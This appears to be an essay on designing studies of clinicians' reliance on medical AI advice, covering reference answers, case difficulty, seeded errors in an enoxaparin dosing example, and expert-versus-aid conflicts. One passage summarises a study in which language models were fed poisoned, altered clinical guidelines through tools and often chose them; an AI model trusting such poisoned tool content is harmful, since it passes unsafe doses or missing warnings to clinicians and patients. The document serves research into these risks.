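Sivaraman and colleagues asked five intensive-care physicians to rate the 14 to 16 possible treatments for each patient from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help). Between one and four treatments per patient received the top score, and the researchers counted all of those as optimal. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety benchmark for medical AI, also allows for acceptable alternatives. It covers 4,249 possible actions in 100 cases, with an average of three expert annotations per action.

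Rating every option also helps when people neither fully accept nor fully reject the advice. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one in 56.3% of decisions, but always following the recommendation would have led to an optimal choice in only 31.8%. When the advice was poor, they often picked a neighbouring option, such as the recommended amount of fluid with a different choice about drugs to raise blood pressure. Recording only whether they accepted the advice would count these decisions as rejections.

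The experts should not see the aid's advice while they set the answer. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of hip fractures*, the researchers withheld the AI output from their panel to avoid incorporation bias, which arises when the system under test helps to set the standard for judging it. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, pathologists made the first diagnosis without AI, but colleagues re-examined only the cases where the AI disagreed, so any mistake that the AI and the first pathologist shared stayed in the answer key. In a reliance test, that mistake would count as correct advice, and anyone who caught it would be marked wrong.

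Researchers should write the rule for resolving disagreements before the experts begin. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* has a clear rule for its five specialists, who each read every heart tracing. Three matching votes decide the answer, and a cardiologist settles cases without a majority. The researchers also report how closely the specialists agreed. The five clinicians in *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions* were told to agree unanimously, and the researchers did not keep the individual ratings, so nobody can tell which answers were disputed.

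Often there is no disagreement to record because only one person supplied the answers. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 sets of eye images used to evaluate AI devices. One person supplied the answers for 17% of the sets, two people for 26% and three or more for 25%. The number is unknown for the rest.

A bare majority of experts may be enough for measuring an AI's accuracy, but it is risky in a reliance test. Suppose three of five experts favour an answer, and participants split the same way. Then 40% of participants may reject the "correct" advice for reasons that two of the experts share, and all of them will be counted as under-relying. A stricter rule, such as four votes out of five, reduces the problem. Cases that fail it can still be useful for studying questions that experts have not settled.

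Excluding every doubtful case makes the answer key more reliable, but it also removes some of the cases where a doctor would most want advice. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, for example, excluded scans on which the study's radiologists could not reach a confident diagnosis.

Some disputes come from the wording of the case. One expert might reject the antibiotic for the woman on warfarin, while another would prescribe it and test her blood clotting a few days later. The designer can add that option to the answers, or state that she can't come back for a test.

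The last check is against current guidelines. Choudhury and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 2010 medical textbook to work from, and one physician approved the results. They acknowledge that the cases may not reflect current guidelines, so some of the "correct" recommendations that their participants rejected in 2025 may have been out of date. A designer can guard against this by noting the guideline and its date beside each answer and looking for updates just before the study starts.

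### When the model changes its advice

Even with a secure reference answer, a case can change type if a live model gives the advice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 American physicians a video of an actor playing a patient who had felt oddly tired and short of breath after a walk, but now felt fine and did not think it was a big deal. The physicians also saw a heart tracing. They answered four questions and could revise each answer after receiving advice from GPT-4.

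For the first two questions, everyone saw the same advice, which the researchers had generated in advance. The triage advice matched the reference answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. The researchers repeated their prompts until August 2023, and the wording varied but the recommendations stayed the same. In May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead.

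Before they saw any advice, 62% of the physicians had chosen that stress test. The case with the 2023 advice tests whether physicians accept a correction, but with some of the 2024 advice it would test whether they notice their own error.

Researchers can prevent this by generating the advice once, checking it against the reference answer and showing everyone the saved text. They should also report the prompt, the model version and the date. Their results describe the saved advice and may not apply to the product if it has since changed. If participants query a live model themselves, as they did for Goh and colleagues' last two questions, researchers have to save every reply and later mark it right or wrong.

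### Finding cases that people would miss alone

Correct advice only has to state the reference answer, but most of the cases it accompanies should be hard enough that some clinicians would get them wrong without help. Nearly every clinician would prescribe a suitable antibiotic for the bladder infection in a woman who does not take warfarin, so a clinician who accepts the aid's advice may not have needed it. Such a case is useful only for spotting people who reject even obvious good advice, and one or two are enough for that.

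To find out whether people accept help when they need it, researchers need cases that participants would get wrong alone. The designer could reuse the case of the woman on warfarin and have the aid recommend nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic that is safer with warfarin. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, students without alerts prescribed the dangerous medicine about half the time, so correct advice could change many decisions.

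Unless designers look for cases that people get wrong alone and the AI gets right, they may end up with few of them. In Chanda and colleagues' study, 46 physicians made 736 decisions, first alone and then with an AI system's answer and its sources. Their initial answers were right in 70.8% of the decisions. The physician was wrong at first and the AI was right in only 171 decisions, fewer than a quarter. The physicians corrected 110 of those, or 64.3%.

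A pilot study without the aid can find suitable cases. Suppose 20 clinicians answer four candidate cases alone, and 60 others will take part in the main study. The table shows the expected results if the aid gives correct advice and two-thirds of those who would have been wrong follow it.

| Case | Right alone in pilot (of 20) | Expected right without advice (of 60) | Expected right with advice (of 60) |
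|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 57 | 59 |
| B | 14 | 42 | 54 |
| C | 8 | 24 | 48 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 41 |

Case A is nearly useless for this purpose, because a gain of two people could easily be chance. Case C is good, and Case B is acceptable. Advice could help the most people in Case D, but the answer key may be wrong, because 19 of 20 clinicians disagree with it. If the question has four options, 20 people guessing would get five right on average.

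Goh and colleagues' triage question resembles case D, since only 12% of physicians answered it correctly on their own. It was probably just hard, because some physicians seem to have missed a subtle change in the heart tracing, and some found it reassuring that the symptoms had passed. The researchers gave GPT-4 an advantage by describing the tracing to it in words, but they doubt that this explains the benefit, since the patient's risk score falls in the same category with or without the finding.

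A pilot of 20 people gives only rough estimates. Eight right answers out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 64%. Cases picked for their low scores will also tend to look easier the second time, because some of those low scores were bad luck. Unaided performance is therefore worth measuring again in the main study. An answer-first design does this automatically. Sivaraman and colleagues instead withheld the advice on one randomly chosen case per physician, and physicians chose an optimal treatment in 47.1% of those decisions.

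Results are hard to interpret without such a measurement. In the breast imaging study, the early-stage trainees did 32 points better with fitting risk estimates than with misleading ones. Because all the trainees saw an estimate with every case, we can't tell how much of that gap came from good advice helping and how much from bad advice doing harm. Choudhury and colleagues ran a pilot with their first 20 participants, but they used it to check that people understood the questions, not to find out which cases they could solve.

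Some researchers rely on expert opinion instead of a pilot to judge how hard cases are. In *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis*, two senior clinicians sorted cases into three levels of difficulty. This is quicker, but a specialist may misjudge what a nurse or trainee finds hard.

Cases that everyone can solve also complicate the analysis. For some of its data, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimated acceptance by comparing people who saw advice with a control group who didn't. It set the acceptance rate to zero where everyone in the control group already agreed with the AI. But nobody could have shown acceptance in those cases, so leaving them out would be better than counting them as rejections.

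### How difficult the cases should be

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) chose difficult items so that participants would have a reason to consider the AI's answers. The participants were university students in science and engineering who earned money for each correct answer.

In the first of three experiments, 27 students solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel of a pattern. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could revise their answer after each. Each block of puzzles ended once a student had disagreed with the AI four times, which gave the researchers enough disagreements to study without tiring the students. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after students saw the AI's answer and did not improve further with an explanation.

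For the second experiment, the researchers built a pool of puzzles that most of the first group had got wrong, plus other hard ones. They chose ten for each condition so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four, without altering any of its answers. Twenty students working alone got 24.6% right, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight options. The four groups of 20 students with AI help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%.

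In the third experiment, 80 students answered ten hard questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, again with an AI that was right on six. To correct a wrong AI answer, a student had to reject it and find the right one. The table gives results from the second and third experiments.

| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected |
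|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | AI's written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| LSAT | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| LSAT | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| LSAT | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| LSAT | AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

On the LSAT questions, students who saw the AI's explanations did best, getting 72.5% right overall compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. On the puzzles, the differences between kinds of support could be due to chance. Cohen and colleagues can't say why the results differed between the tasks, because the models and the quality of the explanations differed too.

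The unaided group shows that very few students could solve the puzzles alone, so most of those who followed right answers must have gained from the advice. The LSAT questions had no unaided group, so some of the students who followed the AI may have known the answer already. Participants in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) got 36.0% of LSAT questions right alone, but that figure can't be used here because they answered a different selection of questions, with a 20% chance of guessing correctly instead of 25%.

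Hard items are less suitable for testing wrong advice, because a student who can't solve a puzzle can't correct the AI's answer, however suspicious she is. Students working alone solved only 24.6% of the puzzles. Students with written explanations corrected only 16.2% of wrong answers, but this isn't clear evidence of severe over-reliance, because most of those who accepted a wrong answer would probably have been wrong anyway.

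Designers should choose difficulty separately for correct and wrong advice. Correct advice is most informative on cases that many people would miss, and wrong advice on cases that many would get right. But the split must not be complete, because if every hard case came with correct advice and every easy one with wrong advice, a participant could do very well by following the aid whenever she felt unsure.

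### Correct advice that looks wrong

People may get a case wrong because they have no idea what the answer is, or because they are confident of a wrong one. Correct advice will seem helpful in the first situation and mistaken in the second, so the second is a harder test of under-reliance. A clinician who rejects whatever she would not have done herself will catch every error she could have caught alone, but the aid can never improve her decisions. Researchers will not notice this problem unless some of the correct advice is surprising.

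In an invented example, a routine test finds bacteria in the urine of a 74-year-old woman who has no symptoms and no surgery planned. The aid advises against an antibiotic. Guidelines generally support this because treatment does such patients little good and can do harm, but a clinician may feel that a positive test calls for treatment. A pilot study would show how many clinicians feel this way.

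The evidence on how people respond to such advice is mixed. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes earlier research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Cohen and colleagues found a similar pattern in their first experiment, where students who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. But many of the gains in Goh and colleagues' study came from the triage question, where the advice contradicted what most physicians had decided.

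*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) includes data on radiologists who estimated probabilities and saw an AI's estimate. When the AI was fairly certain, the radiologists' estimates moved further if it contradicted an extreme opinion than if they had started near the middle. Even a large change in an estimate can leave a decision unchanged. A radiologist who goes from 95% to 60% sure of pneumonia after seeing the advice may still treat the patient for it. Researchers can measure both effects by asking participants how sure they are before and after the advice, as well as what they would do.

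Surprising advice also needs an especially secure reference answer, because many participants will reject it and researchers must be able to show that rejecting it was a mistake. A biopsy result or a clear guideline is better support than a panel's opinion. The case must also include the facts that justify the advice. If the description of the 74-year-old left out whether she had symptoms, a clinician who rejected the advice might only be cautious.

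## Writing cases with wrong advice, from obvious to subtle

A designer can turn correct advice into wrong advice by changing a drug, a dose or a single line. Nearly everyone will reject the result if it is absurd and accept it if no clinician could find the error. In the second case, the study will record over-reliance that nobody could have avoided. Most useful errors lie between these extremes, and the designer needs a way to tell how hard each one is to find.

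### Natural and seeded errors

Researchers can collect natural errors, which a real model made without being told to, or create seeded errors, which they put into the advice on purpose.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) used natural errors. A model estimated the chances that each of 45 real hospital patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways), and the researchers left its mistakes in place. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it, including three for whom at least one of the model's estimates was suspect. About nine in ten of the suspect estimates were wrong. On decisions where the estimate was suspect, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time on their own and 50% of the time after seeing the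 estimates.

People would have got 38 of every 100 decisions wrong without the model's advice, so the model accounts for only about 12 of the 50 wrong answers. Researchers who use a model's natural errors need to measure how often people err without it, because the model may fail on patients who are hard for people too.

Natural errors are also scarce. Researchers need about 200 cases to find ten errors from an aid that is right 95% of the time, and all ten may be of one kind. If they select cases that the aid got wrong, the errors are still natural but occur more often than they would in normal use. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, for example, the AI system's list of ten possible diagnoses lacked the right one in eight of the 16 cases.

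Giving participants a live model creates a different problem, because those who ask different questions can get different answers, leaving researchers with no common error to study. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, for example, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) let 185 medical students consult a chatbot about a case and revise their diagnoses. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26, and both groups rated the AI as more influential than the students whose accuracy stayed the same did.

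Natural errors are useful mainly because they show how models really fail. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists a test by Grolleau and colleagues in which 25 of 100 AI-written clinical summaries left out relevant information and only two contained invented material. A designer who made up the errors could easily include more inventions than omissions. Natural advice may also be only partly wrong, like the sepsis recommendations in Sivaraman and colleagues' study, where physicians kept some elements and changed others.

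Researchers can also study errors that occur naturally in real care, where planting them would be unethical. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received drugs they didn't need.

Seeding gives researchers more control. They can show everyone the same error, choose a patient whom most participants would treat correctly without advice, and show the same patient with correct advice for comparison. They can also include a dangerous failure that is too rare to collect.

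Wrong advice can greatly reduce accuracy. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. Twelve of the ratings were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the supplied rating was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the AI product did not exist.

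An error that a designer plants in the advice may be one that no real model would make. Planting it may also leave inconsistencies that reveal it. For example, a designer might change the advice to recommend the antibiotic for the woman on warfarin but forget to edit the explanation, which still warns about bleeding. A participant could then catch the error by noticing that the advice contradicts itself, without checking the patient's medicines.

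A good compromise is to collect natural errors, for example from an audit like the one by Normand and colleagues, and seed them into controlled cases. The designer keeps each error, writes a new patient case around it, and asks someone who knows the aid whether the finished text resembles its usual output.

### One prescription, three errors

Here is an invented case that a designer could use in several versions:

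> A 72-year-old woman in hospital has a blood clot in her leg. She weighs 65 kg. Her creatinine clearance, a measure of how fast her kidneys filter blood, is 25 ml per minute. She takes amlodipine for high blood pressure and naproxen for knee pain. The hospital's protocol is to treat such clots with enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner.

The standard dose of enoxaparin is 1 mg per kilogram every 12 hours. The drug builds up in the body when clearance is below 30, so those patients get that dose only once a day. Naproxen makes bleeding more likely and can damage weak kidneys further. The reference answer is therefore 65 mg of enoxaparin once a day and no more naproxen.

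| Version | What the aid recommends | Fact that exposes the error | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 65 mg once a day; stop naproxen | None | Accept |
| Obvious error | 650 mg once a day; stop naproxen | She weighs 65 kg | Cut the dose to 65 mg |
| Subtle error | 65 mg every 12 hours; stop naproxen | Her clearance is 25 | Give it once a day |
| Omission | 65 mg once a day | Her medicines include naproxen | Accept the dose and stop naproxen |

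The obvious error is ten times the right dose. A nurse would need five of the largest ready-filled syringes to give it. The subtle error is the dose that would be right for a woman of the same weight with healthy kidneys, so a clinician who knows the drug well but skips the kidney result may be reassured by the familiar dose.

In the omission version, everything the aid recommends is right, but a clinician who follows it and does nothing else makes what Skitka calls an omission error. Participants need to be able to write the prescription themselves or add to the advice, because a choice between "accept" and "reject" leaves no way to give the right answer. The set should also include a similar patient who takes no naproxen, to identify people who add precautions in every case.

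Omissions may be especially hard to catch. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues had 21 language models choose between a genuine clinical guideline and an altered copy. Guessing would give 50%. The models picked the genuine guideline 93% of the time when the copy was marked as an old version, 52% when it contained a changed dose, and 42% when a safety warning was missing. Clinicians may do better than these models, but they too can question a dose they see on the screen more easily than they can notice a missing warning.

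### Four scales of difficulty

Wrong advice can be subtle in several ways, which a designer can vary separately. One is plausibility, or how reasonable the advice looks before anyone checks it. For this patient, 650 mg is implausible, 200 mg is doubtful and 65 mg every 12 hours looks fine. To measure plausibility, the designer can show clinicians the advice and the patient's weight but hide the kidney result, then ask how likely the advice is to be right.

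Plausible advice often comes with plausible reasons. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed physicians chest X-rays with right and wrong diagnoses, and backed each wrong diagnosis with invented findings. Six radiologists who had not chosen the cases helped check that the advice was plausible. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) recommend judging persuasiveness separately from clinical correctness, because a well-written wrong opinion can shift a physician's decision.

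The designer can also make the error more obvious by adding facts that contradict the advice. The subtle version has one such fact, the clearance of 25. They could add a line from last year's notes about reduced doses, then a pharmacist's comment about her kidneys. If a clinician has a 30% chance of noticing each fact, and the chances are independent, the chance of noticing at least one of *k* facts is 1 − 0.7^*k*, or 30% for one fact, 51% for two and 66% for three. The real gain is probably smaller, because a clinician who skips one part of the record is likely to skip others.

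The effort of checking depends on where the fact is and what the clinician has to do with it. The designer can print the clearance beside the advice, put it on another screen, or replace it with a blood creatinine level of 2.1 mg/dl. In the last version, the clinician has to use a standard formula:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight × 0.85 ÷ (72 × creatinine) = (68 × 65 × 0.85) ÷ (72 × 2.1) ≈ 25

The 0.85 is an adjustment for women. The fact is the same in all three versions, but only the most determined participants will work it out in the third. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Some of Gaube and colleagues' cases were hard to verify. In one, overlapping ribs could pass for a nodule, and physicians needed the viewer's magnifying and contrast tools to tell the difference.

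The designer can also vary the harm that follows if nobody corrects the error. The dose and the record stay the same, but the aid recommends the double dose either until a review the next morning or for ten days. Clinicians who didn't write the case should rate the harm. One model is *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, in which physicians rated errors in AI-written notes from 0 to 5 for the harm they could cause if left uncorrected.

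If the most dangerous errors in a set are also the easiest to see, nobody can tell whether participants caught them because they were dangerous or because they were easy to see. Using two levels on each of the four scales would require 16 versions of one error, more than most studies can include. Varying two scales and holding the others steady is more practical. A hospital that wants to know whether its staff check more carefully when more is at stake would vary harm and effort.

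These changes never alter just one feature of a case. For instance, giving the patient a recent stomach bleed makes the double dose more harmful but also adds evidence that the dose is wrong.

### Errors people missed and errors nobody could catch

To separate participants who never looked at the kidney result from those who looked but didn't know that it matters, the designer can run a pilot with reviewers of the same profession and experience. The reviewers see the same screens as the participants, but the designer warns them that some of the advice is wrong and asks them to find the errors.

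Reviewers should have to name the fact that shows the advice is wrong in each case, because a vague objection could be a guess. The pilot also needs some cases with correct advice, to identify reviewers who object to everything.

The table shows invented results for four errors, with 20 warned reviewers in the pilot and 60 unwarned participants in the main study. The fourth error is a dose limit that changed in a specialist guideline the week before.

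| Error | Reviewers who found it (of 20) | Participants expected to be able to find it (of 60) | Participants who caught it (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 mg of enoxaparin | 20 | 60 | 57 |
| Standard dose despite weak kidneys | 14 | 42 | 21 |
| Naproxen left out | 12 | 36 | 9 |
| Week-old dose limit | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Hardly anyone could have caught the fourth error, so although 58 of the 60 participants accepted it, it belongs in a report on the aid's safety rather than in a test of whether users over-rely on it. The naproxen case is the most worrying for reliance, because about 36 participants could have found the problem if they had looked for it, and only nine did. Half of those who could have caught the double dose did, and the remaining 18 participants probably needed to learn about the drug before any reminder to check would help them.

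These estimates are rough, like those from any pilot of 20 people. If reviewers have an hour and participants have 45 seconds per case, as in one version of Choudhury and colleagues' study, the gap between them may reflect haste rather than trust. Some reviewers should therefore work under the participants' time limit.

A study of patient messages shows why the distinction is useful. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts without edits, and that 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately. If those ranges apply to each error, seven to nine physicians sent the draft untouched, and another four to eight engaged with the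 text enough to edit it but left the error in.

Medical Economics' *pros and cons of ai patient portal messages* adds that all but one of the 20 physicians sent at least one reply with an error. That one physician handled all four safely, which suggests that the errors were possible to catch, but it doesn't show how many of the other 19 would have caught them with a warning.

### Seeded errors in a trial of trained physicians

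The trial mentioned earlier, which used flawed ChatGPT suggestions and 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course, depends heavily on how its errors were written. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial, which Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences led with colleagues from several hospitals and universities in Pakistan.

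The course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The researchers then randomly assigned 22 physicians to each of two groups and gave everyone 75 minutes for six invented cases. Physicians could use their ordinary reference sources and could also open ChatGPT-4o's recommendations for each case. The researchers left the recommendations unmodified for one group and put deliberate errors into three of the six for the other.

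For each case, physicians named three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from.

| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
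| Most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

Each error probably had a larger effect than these differences suggest. If the averages cover all six cases, and both groups did equally well on the three with unaltered advice, the whole loss comes from the other three, at about 28 points each. NEJM Clinician also notes that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the errors could not have misled the physicians who didn't.

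However, Qazi and colleagues had no group without AI, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice, as in the breast imaging study.

The researchers promised "subtle yet clinically significant errors that should be identifiable by trained doctors" in the registration, which MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* reproduces. Syfrah (2025), another copy of the registration, shows that they altered ChatGPT's differential diagnoses (lists of conditions that might explain the symptoms) and called the altered versions "hallucinations". In a second registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), they planned to use flawed information "generated by the LLM", so ChatGPT may have written the errors itself. Neither registration gives an example of the errors.

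An altered list could have a rare disease at the top, lack the right diagnosis, or cite a finding that the patient doesn't have. These errors would differ in how plausible they are and how much effort they take to check, and the 14-point loss can't be attributed to any one kind. The claim that trained doctors should be able to identify the errors is an expectation, since neither registration describes a pilot in which reviewers were warned about them. Some of the loss may come from physicians who checked the advice but did not know enough to correct it.

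The scoring plan adds to the uncertainty because its two versions differ. The best answer for the most likely diagnosis earns two points in the AEA registration but 18 in the version on MedPath, where a case seems to be worth 30 points. Under the MedPath weighting, a participant can lose 60% of the marks for a case through an error that changes the leading diagnosis, but very few through one that only leads to a poor next step.

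Publishing the altered text beside the original, and marking the fact that exposes the error, would answer most of these questions. In a later trial of warning signals, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi's group again put errors in three of six cases.

### The same error from a human

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) object that wrong information from any source has this effect. A wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may also mislead a physician. Automation bias is a tendency to favour automated advice in particular, so a trial in which all the wrong advice comes from an AI can't show that the source made any difference.

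The objection calls for a control group that receives the same error under a human's name. The text must be identical, because otherwise a difference in style could explain the result. These invented scores show how the comparison works:

| Advice labelled as coming from | Score with correct advice | Score with wrong advice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system | 85% | 65% | 20 points |
| A colleague | 84% | 68% | 16 points |

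Wrong information lowers scores by 16 points even when it comes from a colleague, and the AI label adds only four points to that drop. Researchers who tested only the first row would attribute all 20 points to automation bias. If a third group received no advice and scored 75%, they could also see that half of the 20-point drop comes from losing the help of correct advice and half from the harm done by wrong advice.

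The four points are much harder to establish than the 20, because an effect one-fifth the size needs about 25 times as many participants, and comparing two losses instead of measuring one multiplies that number by about four.

Gaube and colleagues had already run this control with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts wrote all the advice. Half the participants read that it came from "CHEST-AI", and the other half read that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson. Both sources had the same description of past performance. Each participant saw eight X-rays, six with correct advice and two with wrong advice.

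Both groups of physicians did far worse with wrong advice, and the label didn't significantly affect their accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as often. The objection therefore has good support, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect of the label, especially among the physicians who weren't radiologists.

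The results also give some evidence about whether physicians could catch the errors. Among radiologists, 28.3% rejected both wrong diagnoses and 27.5% rejected neither, so on average they rejected about half. Gaube and colleagues call the first group critical and the second susceptible. But if every radiologist had an even chance of rejecting each wrong diagnosis, a quarter would have rejected both and a quarter neither, so two errors per person are too few to distinguish careful radiologists from lucky ones. The scoring was also generous, because physicians got credit for rejecting a wrong diagnosis whatever they proposed instead.

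A later experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used the same two labels, and this time physicians rated advice labelled as AI more highly. All the advice was correct, so the experiment couldn't test whether that higher opinion would make them worse at catching errors.

The cause of the loss may not matter much to a hospital deciding whether to buy an aid, because patients suffer either way, but it does matter for choosing a remedy. If clinicians follow wrong advice from anyone, a course on AI's weaknesses addresses only part of the problem, and they may also need practice in checking referral letters.

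### Errors that follow a pattern

The errors so far are isolated slips, but a model can also be wrong in the same way about a whole group of patients. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known test of this, an earlier experiment by the group that later studied natural errors.

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a study in which researchers deliberately trained models to be biased. One model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or older. These errors fall between natural and seeded, because the researchers chose the bias but the model produced each prediction. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They judged two patients without AI, then three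 with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a biased one.

Unaided accuracy was 73.0%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3. Unlike the Lahore trial, this comparison with unaided accuracy provides evidence that wrong advice can leave clinicians worse off than no advice. Showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray the model had used did not significantly reduce the harm.

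Each clinician saw only three biased predictions and had little chance to discover a pattern, so the experiment mainly shows how people respond to individual wrong predictions. As with the aid that can't read discharge letters, testing whether clinicians use such a pattern takes several cases inside the affected group and several outside it. Cases outside the group are needed because a clinician who has merely lost faith in the model will ignore it for younger patients too. The designer also needs cases of patients over 80 who do have pneumonia, because the biased model is right about them.

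The group's 2025 study tested what happens when the aid withholds its doubtful predictions. In place of each withheld prediction, 134 of the 259 clinicians saw a message that the model "defers to you". The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide. They hid every wrong prediction, which no real product could do, and a few correct ones to make the aid less perfect.

Hiding the wrong predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw the message that a prediction had been withheld left more patients without a treatment they needed than clinicians working without AI did, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. Jabbour and colleagues had made them confirm beforehand that a withheld prediction might be positive or negative, but some may still have taken it as a sign that nothing was wrong. Designers testing an AI aid that can withhold its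 advice should therefore write a version of each case in which it does, and compare the results with those of people who work without the aid.

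## Writing cases where the advice and an expert disagree

In most of the cases so far, a clinician has only the patient's details and the aid's advice to consider. On a real ward, she may also have a senior colleague's opinion, a written protocol and a firm view of her own, and the aid may contradict any of them. Cases with such conflicts show whether she still judges the advice well.

### Three kinds of disagreement

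"Disagreement with experts" can mean three things. Take the 72-year-old woman with a blood clot in her leg, who needs 65 mg of enoxaparin once a day because her kidneys are weak. The usual schedule, every 12 hours, would give her too much. If the aid recommends the once-daily dose, it may contradict:

- the participant, a clinician who has already decided on a dose every 12 hours
- a second expert, such as a senior doctor whose note recommends a dose every 12 hours
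- a guideline or consensus, such as a hospital protocol that gives the 12-hourly dose and doesn't mention kidneys

These conflicts test different abilities. A clinician who disagrees with the aid has to decide how far to trust her own judgement. If she reads conflicting opinions from the aid and a senior doctor before forming her own, the doctor's rank may sway her. A conflict between the aid and a protocol tests whether she knows when a rule doesn't fit the patient. A consultant who never defers to the aid over her own judgement might still side with it against a junior colleague, so researchers shouldn't generalise from one kind of conflict to another.

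The designer can write a conflicting colleague's note or protocol into the case, so that every participant faces the same conflict. But the designer can't decide in advance what participants themselves will think. A design in which they answer before seeing the AI's advice shows whether they disagree with it, but the number of disagreements will vary from person to person. Cohen and colleagues dealt with this by giving students puzzles until each had disagreed with the AI four times.

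The reference answer must come from a source independent of both sides of the conflict. If researchers take it from the protocol, the aid will be marked wrong whenever it disagrees with the protocol. The same happens when the aid disagrees with a second expert who sat on the panel that set the answers. For the woman with the clot, the manufacturer's dosing instructions would provide an independent answer.

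### Who is right

A conflict between the aid and the expert doesn't show which side is wrong. If the same side is right in every conflict in a set, a participant can get full marks by always choosing that side, without checking anything. A set therefore needs some conflicts in which the aid is right and some in which the expert is right. It also needs cases in which they agree, because otherwise participants could take the presence of a senior doctor's note as a sign that something was wrong.

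| Who is right | Aid recommends | Senior doctor recommends | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Once a day | Once a day | Accept |
| Only the aid | Once a day | Every 12 hours | Follow the aid |
| Only the doctor | Every 12 hours | Once a day | Follow the doctor |
| Neither; they share an error | Every 12 hours | Every 12 hours | Reject both and give it once a day |
| Neither; they make different errors | Every 12 hours | 30 mg once a day, a dose for preventing clots | Reject both and give 65 mg once a day |
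| No settled answer (her kidney function was just below the cut-off yesterday and is just above it today) | Once a day | Every 12 hours | Choose either, give a reason and retest her kidneys |

In the last row, researchers shouldn't count either choice as over-reliance or under-reliance. The case is still useful, because when neither choice is a mistake, people's choices show which source they lean towards.

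The test set should include cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake, because people find agreement reassuring. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) cites a study by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals assessed the risk of recurring ear infections with help from an AI. When the AI confirmed a wrong diagnosis, almost none of the physicians changed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors in the study.

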